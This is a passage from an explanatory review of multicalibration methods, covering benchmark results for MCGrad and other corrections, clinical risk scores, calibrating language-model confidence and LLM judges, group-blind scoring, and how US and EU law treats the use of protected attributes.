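The strongest results for correction come from experiments with that combination. In 2025, Tax and colleagues evaluated MCGrad, Meta's tree-based method, on 11 datasets, each time correcting a logistic regression model. Five were the tabular datasets that Hansen and colleagues had used. The other six were prediction tasks from the American census survey, such as employment and health insurance coverage, with between 616,000 and 3.2 million records each.

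The evaluation measured the noise-normalised error, in standard deviations, over two lists of groups. One was a large collection generated automatically rather than specified in advance, and the other was the short list of named groups from the earlier benchmark. The baselines were isotonic regression, HKRR and the method of Jin, Ngo and colleagues.

| Average reduction in noise-normalised error | Unspecified groups | Named groups |
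|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| HKRR | 1% | 36% |

On the unspecified groups, MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets and never increased it. Each of the other methods increased it on three or four. Results were much closer on the named groups, where MCGrad was best on five datasets and Jin and colleagues' method, which received the list of groups, reduced the error by almost as much. MCGrad's result is still impressive because it received only the characteristics that define the groups, not the list. A developer with a short list of groups to protect has less reason to prefer MCGrad.

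MCGrad also improved the predictions, reducing log loss by 10.4% and raising the area under the precision-recall curve by 8.1% on average. The curve plots the share of a model's flags that are correct against the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, and the area under it is a common measure of ranking when outcomes are rare. HKRR lowered this area by 5% on average, and isotonic regression by 1%.

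Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the findings of Hansen's team that isotonic regression is often competitive and that developers may have to trade accuracy for multicalibration. The contradiction is weaker than it sounds because MCGrad adds hundreds of trees to a logistic regression, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Much of the gain in log loss may come from using a stronger model. The benchmark did not include the obvious comparison, a gradient-boosted model trained directly on the same data and then passed through isotonic regression.

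One of their side experiments bears on this objection. It limited MCGrad to a single round, which amounts to adding one set of boosted trees to the logistic regression. The noise-normalised error was more than twice as high as with repeated rounds on six of the 11 datasets, and log loss was at least about 2% worse on eight. So repeating the rounds gave improvements that one ordinary batch of small trees did not. But the single round had only about 94 trees with five leaves each, and a developer training a boosted model from scratch could use many more.

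*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026), by five of MCGrad's developers, proves that the changes from one round to the next shrink as the rounds go on. The guaranteed limit on the error in the training data falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. But more rounds also carry a risk, and in the paper's experiments on real data the method still had to stop early, based on held-out records. A developer therefore has to set some data aside even for a method that does not harm the average prediction.

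MCGrad's speed advantage is less disputed. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for HKRR and about 1,300 for Jin and colleagues' method. Its prediction time did not grow with the number of groups.

### In production at Meta

Benchmarks on public data don't show whether the method helps models that engineers have already tuned. Tax and colleagues reported results for 147 of Meta's models. On one platform, Looper, 27 models already used gradient-boosted trees followed by Platt scaling. Meta tested each of them on live traffic against a version with MCGrad. In 24 of the 27 tests, the MCGrad version was significantly better on the chosen measure and replaced the original. This partly answers the objection about logistic regression, since these models were already strong.

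On a second platform, Meta ran MCGrad on the output of 120 models and compared the results with the original scores. Log loss improved for 88.7% of the models and ECE for 86%. The median improvement in log loss was small, at 1.4%, while the median ECE fell by 54%. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%, with a median reduction of 0.9%.

Some models got worse. In the later round, the worst tenth of models had an ECE at least 26% higher and a log loss at least 1.75% higher than before. Tax and colleagues traced most of a sample of failures from both rounds to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from clearly different populations. MCGrad's validation check gives no protection when the validation set doesn't resemble the people the model is used on. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do harm when the population changes after training,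 which is common for lenders and hospitals because their applicants and patients change every year.

A larger gap in the production evidence is the lack of subgroup results, since every figure is an average over all of a model's users. The 24 promotions show that MCGrad is good for business and are consistent with it correcting errors in particular groups, but a model's average can improve while the error in its worst group grows. The people who built the method and the company that uses it also ran the tests. Nobody outside Meta can check the production results, although the code for the public benchmark is available.

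### Making more data instead of holding it back

If holding back data reduces accuracy, a developer might create extra training records. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested this in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two people's records. A blended record might combine 70% of a person who has a job with 30% of one who does not, giving an outcome of 0.7. A variant called Fair Mixup blends people from inside and outside a minority group and penalises the model for treating them differently.

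The 80 tasks were to predict employment or income from census data for each of the ten most populous American states in four different years. The groups were racial groups, disabled people, and disabled members of each racial group, up to 81 in all. The comparison covered 13 ways of training a network, including an HKRR-style correction that used a quarter of the data.

Their score is the average of the percentage rise in balanced accuracy and the percentage fall in the worst group's error. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. With all the groups included, correction alone scored 8.3 for employment and 9.9 for income, Mixup alone scored 2.9 and 1.2, and the two together scored highest, at 10.4 and 11.6. No method lowered balanced accuracy by more than 1.25% on average, so these scores imply that the combination cut the worst group's error by about 21%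 for employment and 24% for income, compared with about 17% and 20% for correction alone.

Fair Mixup made results worse in nearly every setting. It helped only on the employment task with disabled people as the sole protected group, which is close to the setting its inventors designed it for. Halevy and colleagues think the harm came from balancing the training batches by group, which limits how much the network learns about everyone else.

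Correction also failed in that single-group setting, where it raised the error for disabled people by about 30% on the employment task and 35% on the income task. Disabled people are a large group, and the network was already much better calibrated for them than for the small racial groups. The correction had little real error to remove and added noise, much as HKRR did to the network on MEPS.

The size of the improvements is somewhat doubtful because Halevy and colleagues measured the largest gap in any group and score bin, with no minimum number of people. The smallest group had about 30 members on average, and a group qualified if it had at least one disabled member in each part of the data. If a bin holds only one person, who has a score of 0.20 and turns out to have a job, the gap is 0.80, however good the model is. Averaging over 40 datasets and ten repeats makes the comparison between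 methods more trustworthy than any single figure, but some of the measured worst-group error is chance variation in small bins, which no method could correct.

### Correcting with incomplete labels

Reliable outcome data may be scarcer than records. For example, a hospital might have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a large pool of untested patients. Futami and Ishida showed in 2026 that such data can be enough to measure and correct subgroup errors, as long as the hospital knows the disease's overall base rate.

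Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and 5% of the confirmed cases are women over 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, so these cases make up 0.5% of all patients. If the auditor estimates from the untested pool that women over 60 with such scores make up 2% of all patients, the disease rate among them is 25%, which the auditor can compare with their average score. The estimate depends heavily on the base rate. If 12% of patients actually have the disease, the rate among these women is 30%, and an average score of 0.25 that looked right is too low.

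They tested this and two other kinds of incomplete label on four of the tables from the 2024 benchmark, with the same six kinds of model and ten random repeats. They had the full labels, so they could compare the estimated errors with the real ones, and the two mostly agreed. The exception was a method that needs a confidence value for each positive case, probably because those values came from another model and contained its mistakes.

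Correction with complete labels did not always help models trained on complete labels, which agrees with the earlier benchmark. A decision tree on the income data shows one reason. Its max ECE stayed at 0.074 after correction because the algorithm changed nothing. The algorithm measures each error over the whole population and stops when the largest is below a tolerance of 0.005, and the tree's largest error by that measure was already 0.0037.

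Models trained on incomplete labels started out worse, so they had more room to improve. When the decision tree learned from positive cases with confidence values, its max ECE was 0.227. The multicalibration method reduced it to 0.133, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.062. Platt scaling also raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.2%. With confirmed cases and an untested pool, the multicalibration method reduced the max ECE from 0.129 to 0.113, while Platt scaling increased it to 0.154. On the larger models for faces and online comments, none of the methods reduced accuracy much. Futami and Ishida describe Platt scaling as strong for overall calibration but less reliable for the worst group.

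### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of base model. Unlike logistic regression, neural networks and random forests can learn combinations of characteristics during training. Correction will therefore seem rarely necessary to someone who tests it only on networks, and very effective to someone who tests it only on logistic regression. The logistic regression results in the 2024 benchmark agree with Meta's.

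Data size explains most of the remaining differences in results, and the two teams agree more on this than their conclusions suggest. Among the datasets where MCGrad did best, it reduced the noise-normalised error by 93% on the employment data, which has 3.2 million records, and by 4% on the credit data, which has 30,000. On MEPS, the smallest tabular dataset, it reduced the error by 2.8% and came third. The original error there was 3.9 standard deviations. A single well-calibrated group averages about 1.6, so the worst of many groups could reach 3.9 largely by chance. Hansen and colleagues likewise found their gains on images, text and the larger tabular datasets.

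The metrics also differ in what they can detect. Before correction, the logistic regressions in Meta's benchmark had an average noise-normalised error of 29 standard deviations. In a test set of 640,000 people with scores near 0.50, that corresponds to an error of about 0.018 if the worst group is everybody, or 0.18 if it contains 1% of them. Max smECE could not distinguish an error of 0.018 from noise on a table of 11,000 households. A large percentage reduction in standard deviations may therefore matter a lot to an advertiser with millions of users and very little to a patient.

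The choice of groups matters most for isotonic regression and the methods that need a list of groups. With a dozen large groups, many errors are shared across groups, and a single curve can fix them. With hundreds of automatically generated groups, the worst error is more likely to lie in an unusual combination of characteristics, where only a method that searches for it will help. HKRR reduced error by 36% on named groups but by only 1% on unspecified ones, which shows that a list gives little protection to people outside the groups it names.

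## What has correction achieved in clinical risk models and language models?

Doctors use risk scores to decide who needs a statin, a bone scan or a hospital bed, and several research teams have corrected such scores group by group on real patient records. Other teams have since applied the same algorithms to language models, where the score estimates the chance that an answer is right. Most of the medical work aims at fairness to people, while the two language-model papers from October 2026 described below mainly use the method to make scores more accurate.

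### Heart attacks and fractures in Israel

The largest medical test used the records of Clalit, which provides health care to about half of Israel's population. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, corrected two scores that doctors already used. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and FRAX estimates the risk of a broken bone. They adapted HKRR and defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. According to a 2026 review, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, they had 1,021,041 patients for the heart score and 1,116,324 for the fracture score, with at least 5,000 in every group. They fitted the correction on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

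Both scores were well calibrated for the whole population but poorly in many of the groups. The team compared each group's average score with its outcome rate and measured the variance of the result across groups. Correction reduced this variance by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. Because variance is in squared units, the typical error fell by less, about 89% and 76% respectively.

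This is a far larger gain than most of the tabular benchmarks showed. The likely reason is that neither score had been fitted to Clalit's patients, so there was a lot of error to remove, and a million records were enough to estimate each group's rate accurately.

The headline figure compares averages, as multiaccuracy does, so it could miss a group whose low scores are too low and high scores too high. According to the review, the team also checked the Brier score and the calibration slope, which shows whether scores are too extreme. A bigger limitation is that the test patients came from the same health system as the patients used to fit the correction.

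### Emergency admissions in Boston

A score that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed lets a hospital start looking for one early. If the score understates a group's risk, patients in that group may wait longer. La Cava and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests to predict admission, using data from 173,561 visits to a Boston hospital. The hospital admitted 11% of Black women and 42% of white men.

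They compared ordinary multicalibration with their proportional version, which limits each error to a share of the group's outcome rate. They used 100 random splits of the data, testing on a fifth of the visits each time. For the random forests, the proportional method cut the largest error in any combination of group and score bin by 23%, while the ordinary method cut it by 19%. The proportional method cut the largest error as a share of the outcome rate by 79% for the forests and 40% for the logistic regressions. The AUC changed by less than 0.1%.

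Even with each method at its best settings, the median worst error remained large, between 0.11 and 0.15. For logistic regression, the ordinary method did best on this measure at settings where it typically made no changes. This resembles the benchmark results in which there was no useful correction to make.

The experiment also left out many patients, because its settings required a group to make up at least 5% or 10% of visits. Only five of the 14 combinations of ethnicity and gender reach 5%, and none of the five is Asian or American Indian. Women whose ethnicity is missing from the record also fall short of 5%. The hospital admitted 79% of the patients with missing ethnicity, compared with 31% of patients overall, perhaps because staff are less likely to ask very sick people for it. Correcting for this group would improve the score, but its members have little in common except the missing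 information.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, lowered the floor to 0.1% of visits. It tested how much it helps to correct intersections directly. The researchers corrected a model by ethnicity and gender separately, then corrected the same original model for every combination of the two, and measured the error in the combinations both times. The table shows the reductions they first reported.

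| | Adults, Beth Israel Deaconess | Children, Boston Children's Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 160,016 | 22,222 |
| Fall in subgroup ECE, attributes corrected separately | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Fall in subgroup ECE, intersections corrected | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| AUC before and after correcting intersections | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.87 |

In the published version, correcting intersections gave an extra reduction of 5.7% to 11.1%. At the children's hospital, correcting for ethnicity and gender separately achieved most of the gain, which suggests that much of the error there was common to a whole ethnic group or a whole gender. Correcting for ethnicity alone reduced the errors more than correcting for gender alone.

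These percentages describe the subgroups together, so they don't show how much the worst one improved. Lett and colleagues report that the error also fell in the smallest group of adults, American Indian and Alaska Native men, who made up 0.11% of visits, or fewer than 200 in eight years. By the 1/√n rule for ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 0.07 even on all of those visits together, so the reported drop is weak evidence of improvement.

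The study also tried to reduce missed admissions, with a different algorithm that changes the model during training. Correcting for intersections of attributes again did better than correcting for each attribute separately, by an additional 4.5%. Lett and colleagues did not combine the two goals in a single model, and they leave hospitals to decide which matters more. Kleinberg's theorem rules out meeting both exactly when admission rates differ this much between groups.

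### Moving a score to a new population

None of these studies tested a correction on patients from a different health system, where a score may need correcting again. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) reports that in Singapore, the version of the Pooled Cohort Equations for white Americans overstated risk for Chinese and Malay people. Recalibration improved the fit for every combination of sex and ethnicity in one group of volunteers. In a second group, the recalibrated score was better than the original but still misjudged the risk of Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women. Both groups came from the same small country, so a correction that works in one health system may well fail in another.

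When populations don't overlap, a simple correction for each can be enough. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) covers four models in three populations: African migrants, middle-aged residents of Soweto, and people in northern Sweden. Adjusting two numbers, as Platt scaling does, brought the predicted number of cases close to the actual number in all three. The best model in each population then had an average error of 1.2 percentage points or less. FINDRISK was the most accurate for the migrants and the Swedes but the least accurate in Soweto, so the model still had to be chosen for each population.

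Some scores need no correction by group. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports that predicted and actual cases matched closely for Black and white patients and for men and women. The average error was 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the other groups. The researchers measured these errors but did not correct them. The errors differed between groups by less than one percentage point, which would rarely change a doctor's decision.

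Medical researchers have also used multicalibration for reasons unrelated to fairness. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one team needed a model of the risk of death but had no records of individual patients who had died. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) describes how they built a baseline model that predicts the risk of severe respiratory infection, then ran the multicalibration algorithm until the model's average scores matched the death rates that Chinese authorities had published for each age group and sex. They had hoped to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but doubted the quality of the published figures. Because the method needs only an outcome rate for each group, a hospital can use published statistics when it lacks its own data, but any mistakes in those statistics carry over into the scores.

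### Audits of invented patients and skin cancer

*KAISEN*, a 2026 audit, tests models on computer-generated patients, with 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. It groups the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and housing, and by three combinations of characteristics, which gives 1,248 pairings of a disease and a group. Across these pairings, the average ECE was 0.069, but the average error in a group's worst score bin was 0.341, about five times as high.

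*KAISEN* treats the second figure, a worst-bin error of 0.341, as a sign that the scores are badly wrong in places, but chance could explain much of it. The median group had 308 patients in the test data. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.06 in a group of that size, close to the average that the audit found. The worst bin is even noisier because the audit set no minimum number of patients per bin. A bin holding one patient with a score of 0.35 has an error of 0.65 if that patient falls ill. The audit did not estimate the worst-bin error of a perfectly calibrated score, so the figure is hard to interpret.

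*KAISEN* also tested corrections on groups defined by insurance. Fitting a separate Platt curve for each group lowered the average ECE from 0.064 to 0.058 and improved it in 33 of 48 runs, but the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates shrank in only 19 of the 48 runs. Choosing a separate cut-off for each group shrank that gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average, but did not change calibration, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

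Like the book on data governance discussed earlier, the audit advises choosing the fairness measure to suit the decision. It prioritizes missed-case rates for follow-up visits and sepsis alarms, and calibration in each group when doctors use a predicted risk of death to discuss treatment with a family. The audit's figures come from invented patients, so they are not evidence about inequality in real hospitals, but its advice doesn't depend on those patients.

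The second audit, reported in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025), used 10,982 real images to examine the program that won a 2020 melanoma-detection competition among 3,308 teams. It applied the test described earlier, which looks for a badly scored group by training models to predict a score's errors. The test detected both overstated and understated risks, and overstated risks were far more common. Age was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to errors in both directions.

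Dominique and colleagues also point out that, at a cut-off that caught 95% of the melanomas, the program flagged 3,157 harmless lesions, compared with 2,469 and 2,294 for the runners-up. This is weaker support than it seems, because false alarms show how well the program ranks lesions, not whether its probabilities are right. Halving every score and the cut-off would flag exactly the same lesions. Dominique and colleagues also set the test's tolerance to zero, so a tiny error can fail a model if there are enough images. The test rejected every version they tried, but a rejection doesn't show that the errors were large enough to affect patients.

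The audit covered a second set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre, which recorded skin tone from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Only 22 images were of type IV skin, three of them melanomas, and none were of types V or VI. Dominique and colleagues therefore limited their comparisons by skin tone to types I and II. They did not correct the score, and correcting it for dark skin would require data that neither collection contains. The audit also cannot show whether the score works for people with dark skin, who have the strongest reason to ask.

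### What a calibrated score means for a language model

A language model can answer fluently whether or not the answer is right. A developer can give each answer a score that estimates its chance of being correct. The outcome Y is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a group is a set of answers, such as all those about medicine.

Detommaso and colleagues brought multicalibration to this problem in 2024. They repeatedly corrected an initial confidence score on the topics where it was off, without changing the language model. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, argue that looking only at topics can hide errors. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often contains clues about whether the answer is right.

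One of their examples concerns questions on computer security. Answers with corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average score of 76%, and 75% of them were right, so the topic looked well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest. The percentages imply about 34 answers in the first set and 53 in the second. If the first set's scores had been accurate, about 26 of its answers should have been right, but only 17 were. That shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations, which is strong evidence even for an example chosen to make a point. The errors in the two sets cancel within the topic, like those of the two races and two sexes within each race.

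Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning. They wrote a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, and had a language model answer them for each response. They then corrected the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives the Brier score on answers held back from the correction.

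| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. On three of the four sets, the raw scores were worse than giving every answer a score of 0.50, which always yields a Brier score of 0.25. A single correction for all answers produced 65% to 86% of the total improvement. Similarly, in the benchmarks on people, isotonic regression often did nearly as well as methods that used the groups.

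The reasoning groups improved accuracy more than they improved calibration by topic. The error in the worst topic was about the same with or without them, and neither version was better on all four sets. Correcting only by reasoning calibrated the scores better for each topic than a single correction for all answers did, although the algorithm never saw the topics. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the errors depend more on how the model reasoned than on the subject. For instance, in all six topics they plotted, the highest scores were too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low for the others.

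They also prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the original groups miss. Even then, a gain is not guaranteed, because the algorithm may take a different and worse series of steps. In practice, the harder requirement is a supply of answers, marked right or wrong, to the kind of questions users will ask. Each corrected score worked best on the set of questions it was fitted to.

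### Correcting language models that act as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer, because human ratings are slow and expensive. The score is the judge's confidence in the first answer, and the outcome is 1 if a human rater preferred it. Judges are known to favour answers for poor reasons, such as their position, their length or being written by a model from the judge's own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats each of these biases as a calibration error in a group. For example, a judge that favours long answers is overconfident in the first answer across the group of comparisons where that answer is longer.

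The method, CaLLM, gives MCGrad the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The researchers tested it on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each, using an open model with 30 billion parameters as the judge. They compared it with the uncorrected judge and four other remedies, such as asking the judge again with the answers swapped and averaging the two results.

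Without being given a list of the groups, CaLLM typically cut the worst group's error, measured relative to the base rate, by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other remedies cut it by 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and the three exceptions came from the two smallest datasets. The comparison is somewhat unequal because CaLLM learned from human ratings. But in all 14 combinations it also beat methods that used the same ratings to fit a single correction for all comparisons.

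Telling the algorithm which comparisons belong to each group reduced the errors further, by an average of 32% for length. The paper gives a mathematical reason. Part of the error that can remain in a group depends on how much of the judge's error the numerical summary misses, multiplied by how much of the group's membership it misses. Naming the group makes the second factor zero, which eliminates this part of the error. A bias that nobody has named can therefore survive if the summary captures neither the error nor the group.

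CaLLM also raised the judge's agreement with human raters by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by about 24%. On the largest dataset, agreement rose from 63% to 69%. The paper proves that correction must improve accuracy when, on the decisions that change, the corrected scores are far enough from 0.50 relative to the remaining calibration error. Some of the gain probably arises because the corrected judge was trained on thousands of human ratings and uses a second description of each answer, which makes it partly a new model of what raters like. The same objection applied to MCGrad's gains over logistic regression.

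The groups in both of these 2026 papers are sets of answers, so their results are not evidence of fairness between groups of people. The toxic-comment experiments in the 2024 benchmark are closer to a fairness test, because their groups were comments that mention particular identities. If a filter overstates the toxicity of those comments, it may silence people writing about themselves. To directly check a language model's scores about people, such as estimates of borrowers' default risk, an auditor would need each person's real outcome and group, as for any other risk score.

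Language model judges are calibrated to human raters' opinions, so if raters prefer long answers regardless of quality, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict that preference and count it as correct. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of the human ratings, and that lower error across groups does not guarantee fairness.

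## Does a model need to see group membership to be calibrated for each group, and is that lawful?

Most of the corrections described so far require knowing which groups a new person belongs to in order to adjust that person's score. Lenders and employers are often not allowed to use that information, and some never collect it. How much accuracy they lose without it depends on how well the rest of a person's data predicts their groups.

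### The same data, different risks

In the first lending example, 1,000 people had a score of 0.30, but the 800 in group A defaulted at 25% and the 200 in group B at 50%. Suppose that all 1,000 look identical to a model that cannot see the group. The model must give them all the same score, so the errors for the two groups add up to at least 25 percentage points. A score of 0.30 is right for the population, but it is 5 points too high for group A and 20 points too low for group B. A score of 0.375 is off by 12.5 points for each group and is too high for the population. No group-blind score can bring the max ECE below 0.125 in this example, however many outcomes the lender records.

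Suppose the model also takes where people live as an input, and that 80% of group B and 5% of group A live in one district. The outcome rate is 45% in the district and 26% elsewhere. If the model uses these rates as scores, group B's ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.09 and group A's from 0.05 to 0.02. If the district matched the group exactly, both errors would be zero. But the 40 members of group A who live in the district now get a score of 0.45 when their real risk is 25%, because they live in the same district as most of group B.

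Brown and Russell used this kind of recovery in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (June 2026), which deals with software that estimates whether two photographs show the same person. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. With one of the recognition models, a single curve converting similarity to probability overestimated the chance that an Asian match was correct and underestimated it for Caucasian matches. Their method also uses the midpoint between the two lists, which carries information about the kind of face. It uses no ethnic labels in training or in use.

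Brown and Russell compared three versions of their correction on nine combinations of dataset and recognition model, counting how many true matches each caught when it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 false matches. One version beat separate curves fitted with the true demographic labels in five of the nine. Because the count pools all groups, it is evidence about accuracy more than calibration within groups, although they report that the worst group's probabilities often improved too. A version with more than 500,000 adjustable numbers did worse than no correction in all nine. They had warned of this, since an ideal score is calibrated for any group that its inputs reveal, but a fitted model can fall short when it has little data or when compressing the photographs loses information about the group.

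### Hiding the group on purpose

Some developers not only leave out race or sex but also train the model to remove every trace of the group from its internal representation, the numbers it computes before it produces a score. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that this can create new bias. If the removal works, both groups get the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average score. A calibrated group's average score equals its base rate, so when base rates differ, at least one group must be miscalibrated. The difference between the groups' average errors equals the difference between their base rates.

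They tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the gap in base rates, they deleted half of the people with the outcome from one group, which was the lower-rate group in the tabular datasets and women in the X-ray tasks. No model received race or sex as an input. For each group, they subtracted the average score from the average outcome, and the table shows how much this value differs between the groups.

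| Data | How well the ordinary model's representation reveals the group (AUC) | Calibration gap, ordinary model | Calibration gap, group information removed | AUC for the outcome, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.89, 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.90, 0.71 |
| Communities and crime | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.85, 0.67 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.75, 0.68 |
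| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.71, 0.64 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.84, 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.85, 0.84 |

Removing the group widened the calibration gap in all seven tasks. For Taiwanese credit, the gap afterwards was 0.11, equal to the difference in base rates. The ordinary models fit the district example. Their gap was 0.02 or less where the group could be predicted almost perfectly from the representation, and between 0.08 and 0.23 where it was harder to predict. Seven tasks with different base rates can't prove the pattern, though. The deletions also exaggerate the problem by making the groups differ in a way that nothing else in the data explains. On the unaltered Taiwanese data, the ordinary model's gap was 0.00.

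Parikh and colleagues also tried hiding group membership only among people with the same outcome, which pushes the groups towards equal error rates. The AUC fell by at most 0.03, but the calibration gap widened on every task, as expected from Kleinberg's theorem.

### The best that a blind score can do

When a lender is not allowed to see the groups, a definition of multicalibration that no score can meet is of little use. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore proposed an "agnostic" version, in which the groups depend on protected data that the score cannot use. It allows a calibration error up to the usual tolerance plus a baseline, which represents the error that is unavoidable without the protected data.

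The obvious baseline is the smallest worst-case error, over all groups and score bins, that any blind score can reach. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this baseline rewards hedging. Suppose that half of a population has a 50% risk regardless of group. In the second half, everyone in one group has the outcome and nobody in the other group does. A blind score should be 0.50 for everybody. But a developer could halve the largest error in any one bin by moving a quarter of the second half to 0.33 and another quarter of it to 0.67, even though this makes the predictions worse.

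Their definition rules this out by requiring that two people get the same score if their data imply the same probabilities of group membership. The baseline becomes the lowest worst-group average error that any blind score can achieve. In the lending example, this is 0.04 when measured over the whole population, because 80% of people times 5 points and 20% times 20 points both equal 0.04. The score of 0.30 meets this baseline, so it passes even though it is off by 20 points for group B. An agnostic guarantee shows that a score is about as good as a blind score can be, and a buyer should not take it to mean that the score is calibrated within groups.

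The algorithm shifts each score according to the probability that someone with that person's data belongs to a given group, without looking up the person's actual group. The developer still needs group labels to estimate those probabilities. The score also depends on a guess about the person's group, which could matter a great deal to a court.

### Which uses the law permits

An organisation can use group data to audit a score, to fit a correction, or to score a new person, and lawmakers have treated these uses differently. An audit requires group labels only for people whose outcomes are known. Fitting a correction uses those labels to change the scoring rule, and the new rule may or may not use group as an input. Scoring by group requires a group label for every applicant.

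| Rule | Auditing | Fitting a correction | Scoring a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment tests | Not restricted by the ban on score adjustment | Unsettled if the final score ignores the group | Banned for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin |
| US lending | Allowed as a self-test | Doubtful with self-test data | Banned for race and sex; allowed for age, with limits |
| Wisconsin sentencing (*State v. Loomis*) | Judges must see a warning that tools need monitoring | Not decided | Sex allowed |
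| US clinical tools, 2024 rule | Hospitals must look for tools that use race, sex and similar inputs | One possible way to reduce the risk | No outright ban |
| EU AI Act, 2024 text | Allowed for high-risk systems, under strict conditions | Allowed on the same conditions | Outside the permission |

**Employment.** Section 703(l) of Title VII, the employment part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code), forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991 to end race norming, the practice of reporting each applicant's rank within their own racial group. The section has no exception for accuracy, so an employer could not adjust Black candidates' scores even if a test overpredicted their performance, as Cleary found for Black students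 at one college, or underpredicted it.

A hiring test therefore cannot use separate calibration curves by race. The law is less clear when a developer applies a single curve to every applicant but picked it because it lowered the highest error among racial groups. Race influenced that choice, and no court appears to have decided whether this alters results on the basis of race. Employers still have a reason to audit their tests, because Title VII lets applicants challenge a test with unequal effects unless the employer shows that it is job related and necessary to the business.

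The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. This stops a lender from correcting the errors that Coots and colleagues found, which can help Black borrowers, who would otherwise be charged more, and hurt women, who would otherwise be charged less.

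The rules for age are different. A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict default, provided that it does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. Lenders may also use one scorecard for people under 30 and another for everyone else, which is close to calibrating each group separately. But if the scores of borrowers aged 62 or over are too favourable, the lender may not use their age to correct them.

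Auditing calibration by race or sex requires data that lenders mostly may not ask for. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lists self-tests and legally required monitoring among the exceptions to the ban on asking. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may not use information about race or sex to evaluate creditworthiness. Using it to fit a correction also seems prohibited, because the correction becomes part of the evaluation, but the commentary does not mention recalibration.

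The incentive to audit weakened when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from the regulation. For decades, a neutral practice could be unlawful under that test if it harmed a protected group without good justification. The agency argues that the statute bans only intentional discrimination because it lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on elsewhere. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that says courts may consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question for this statute.

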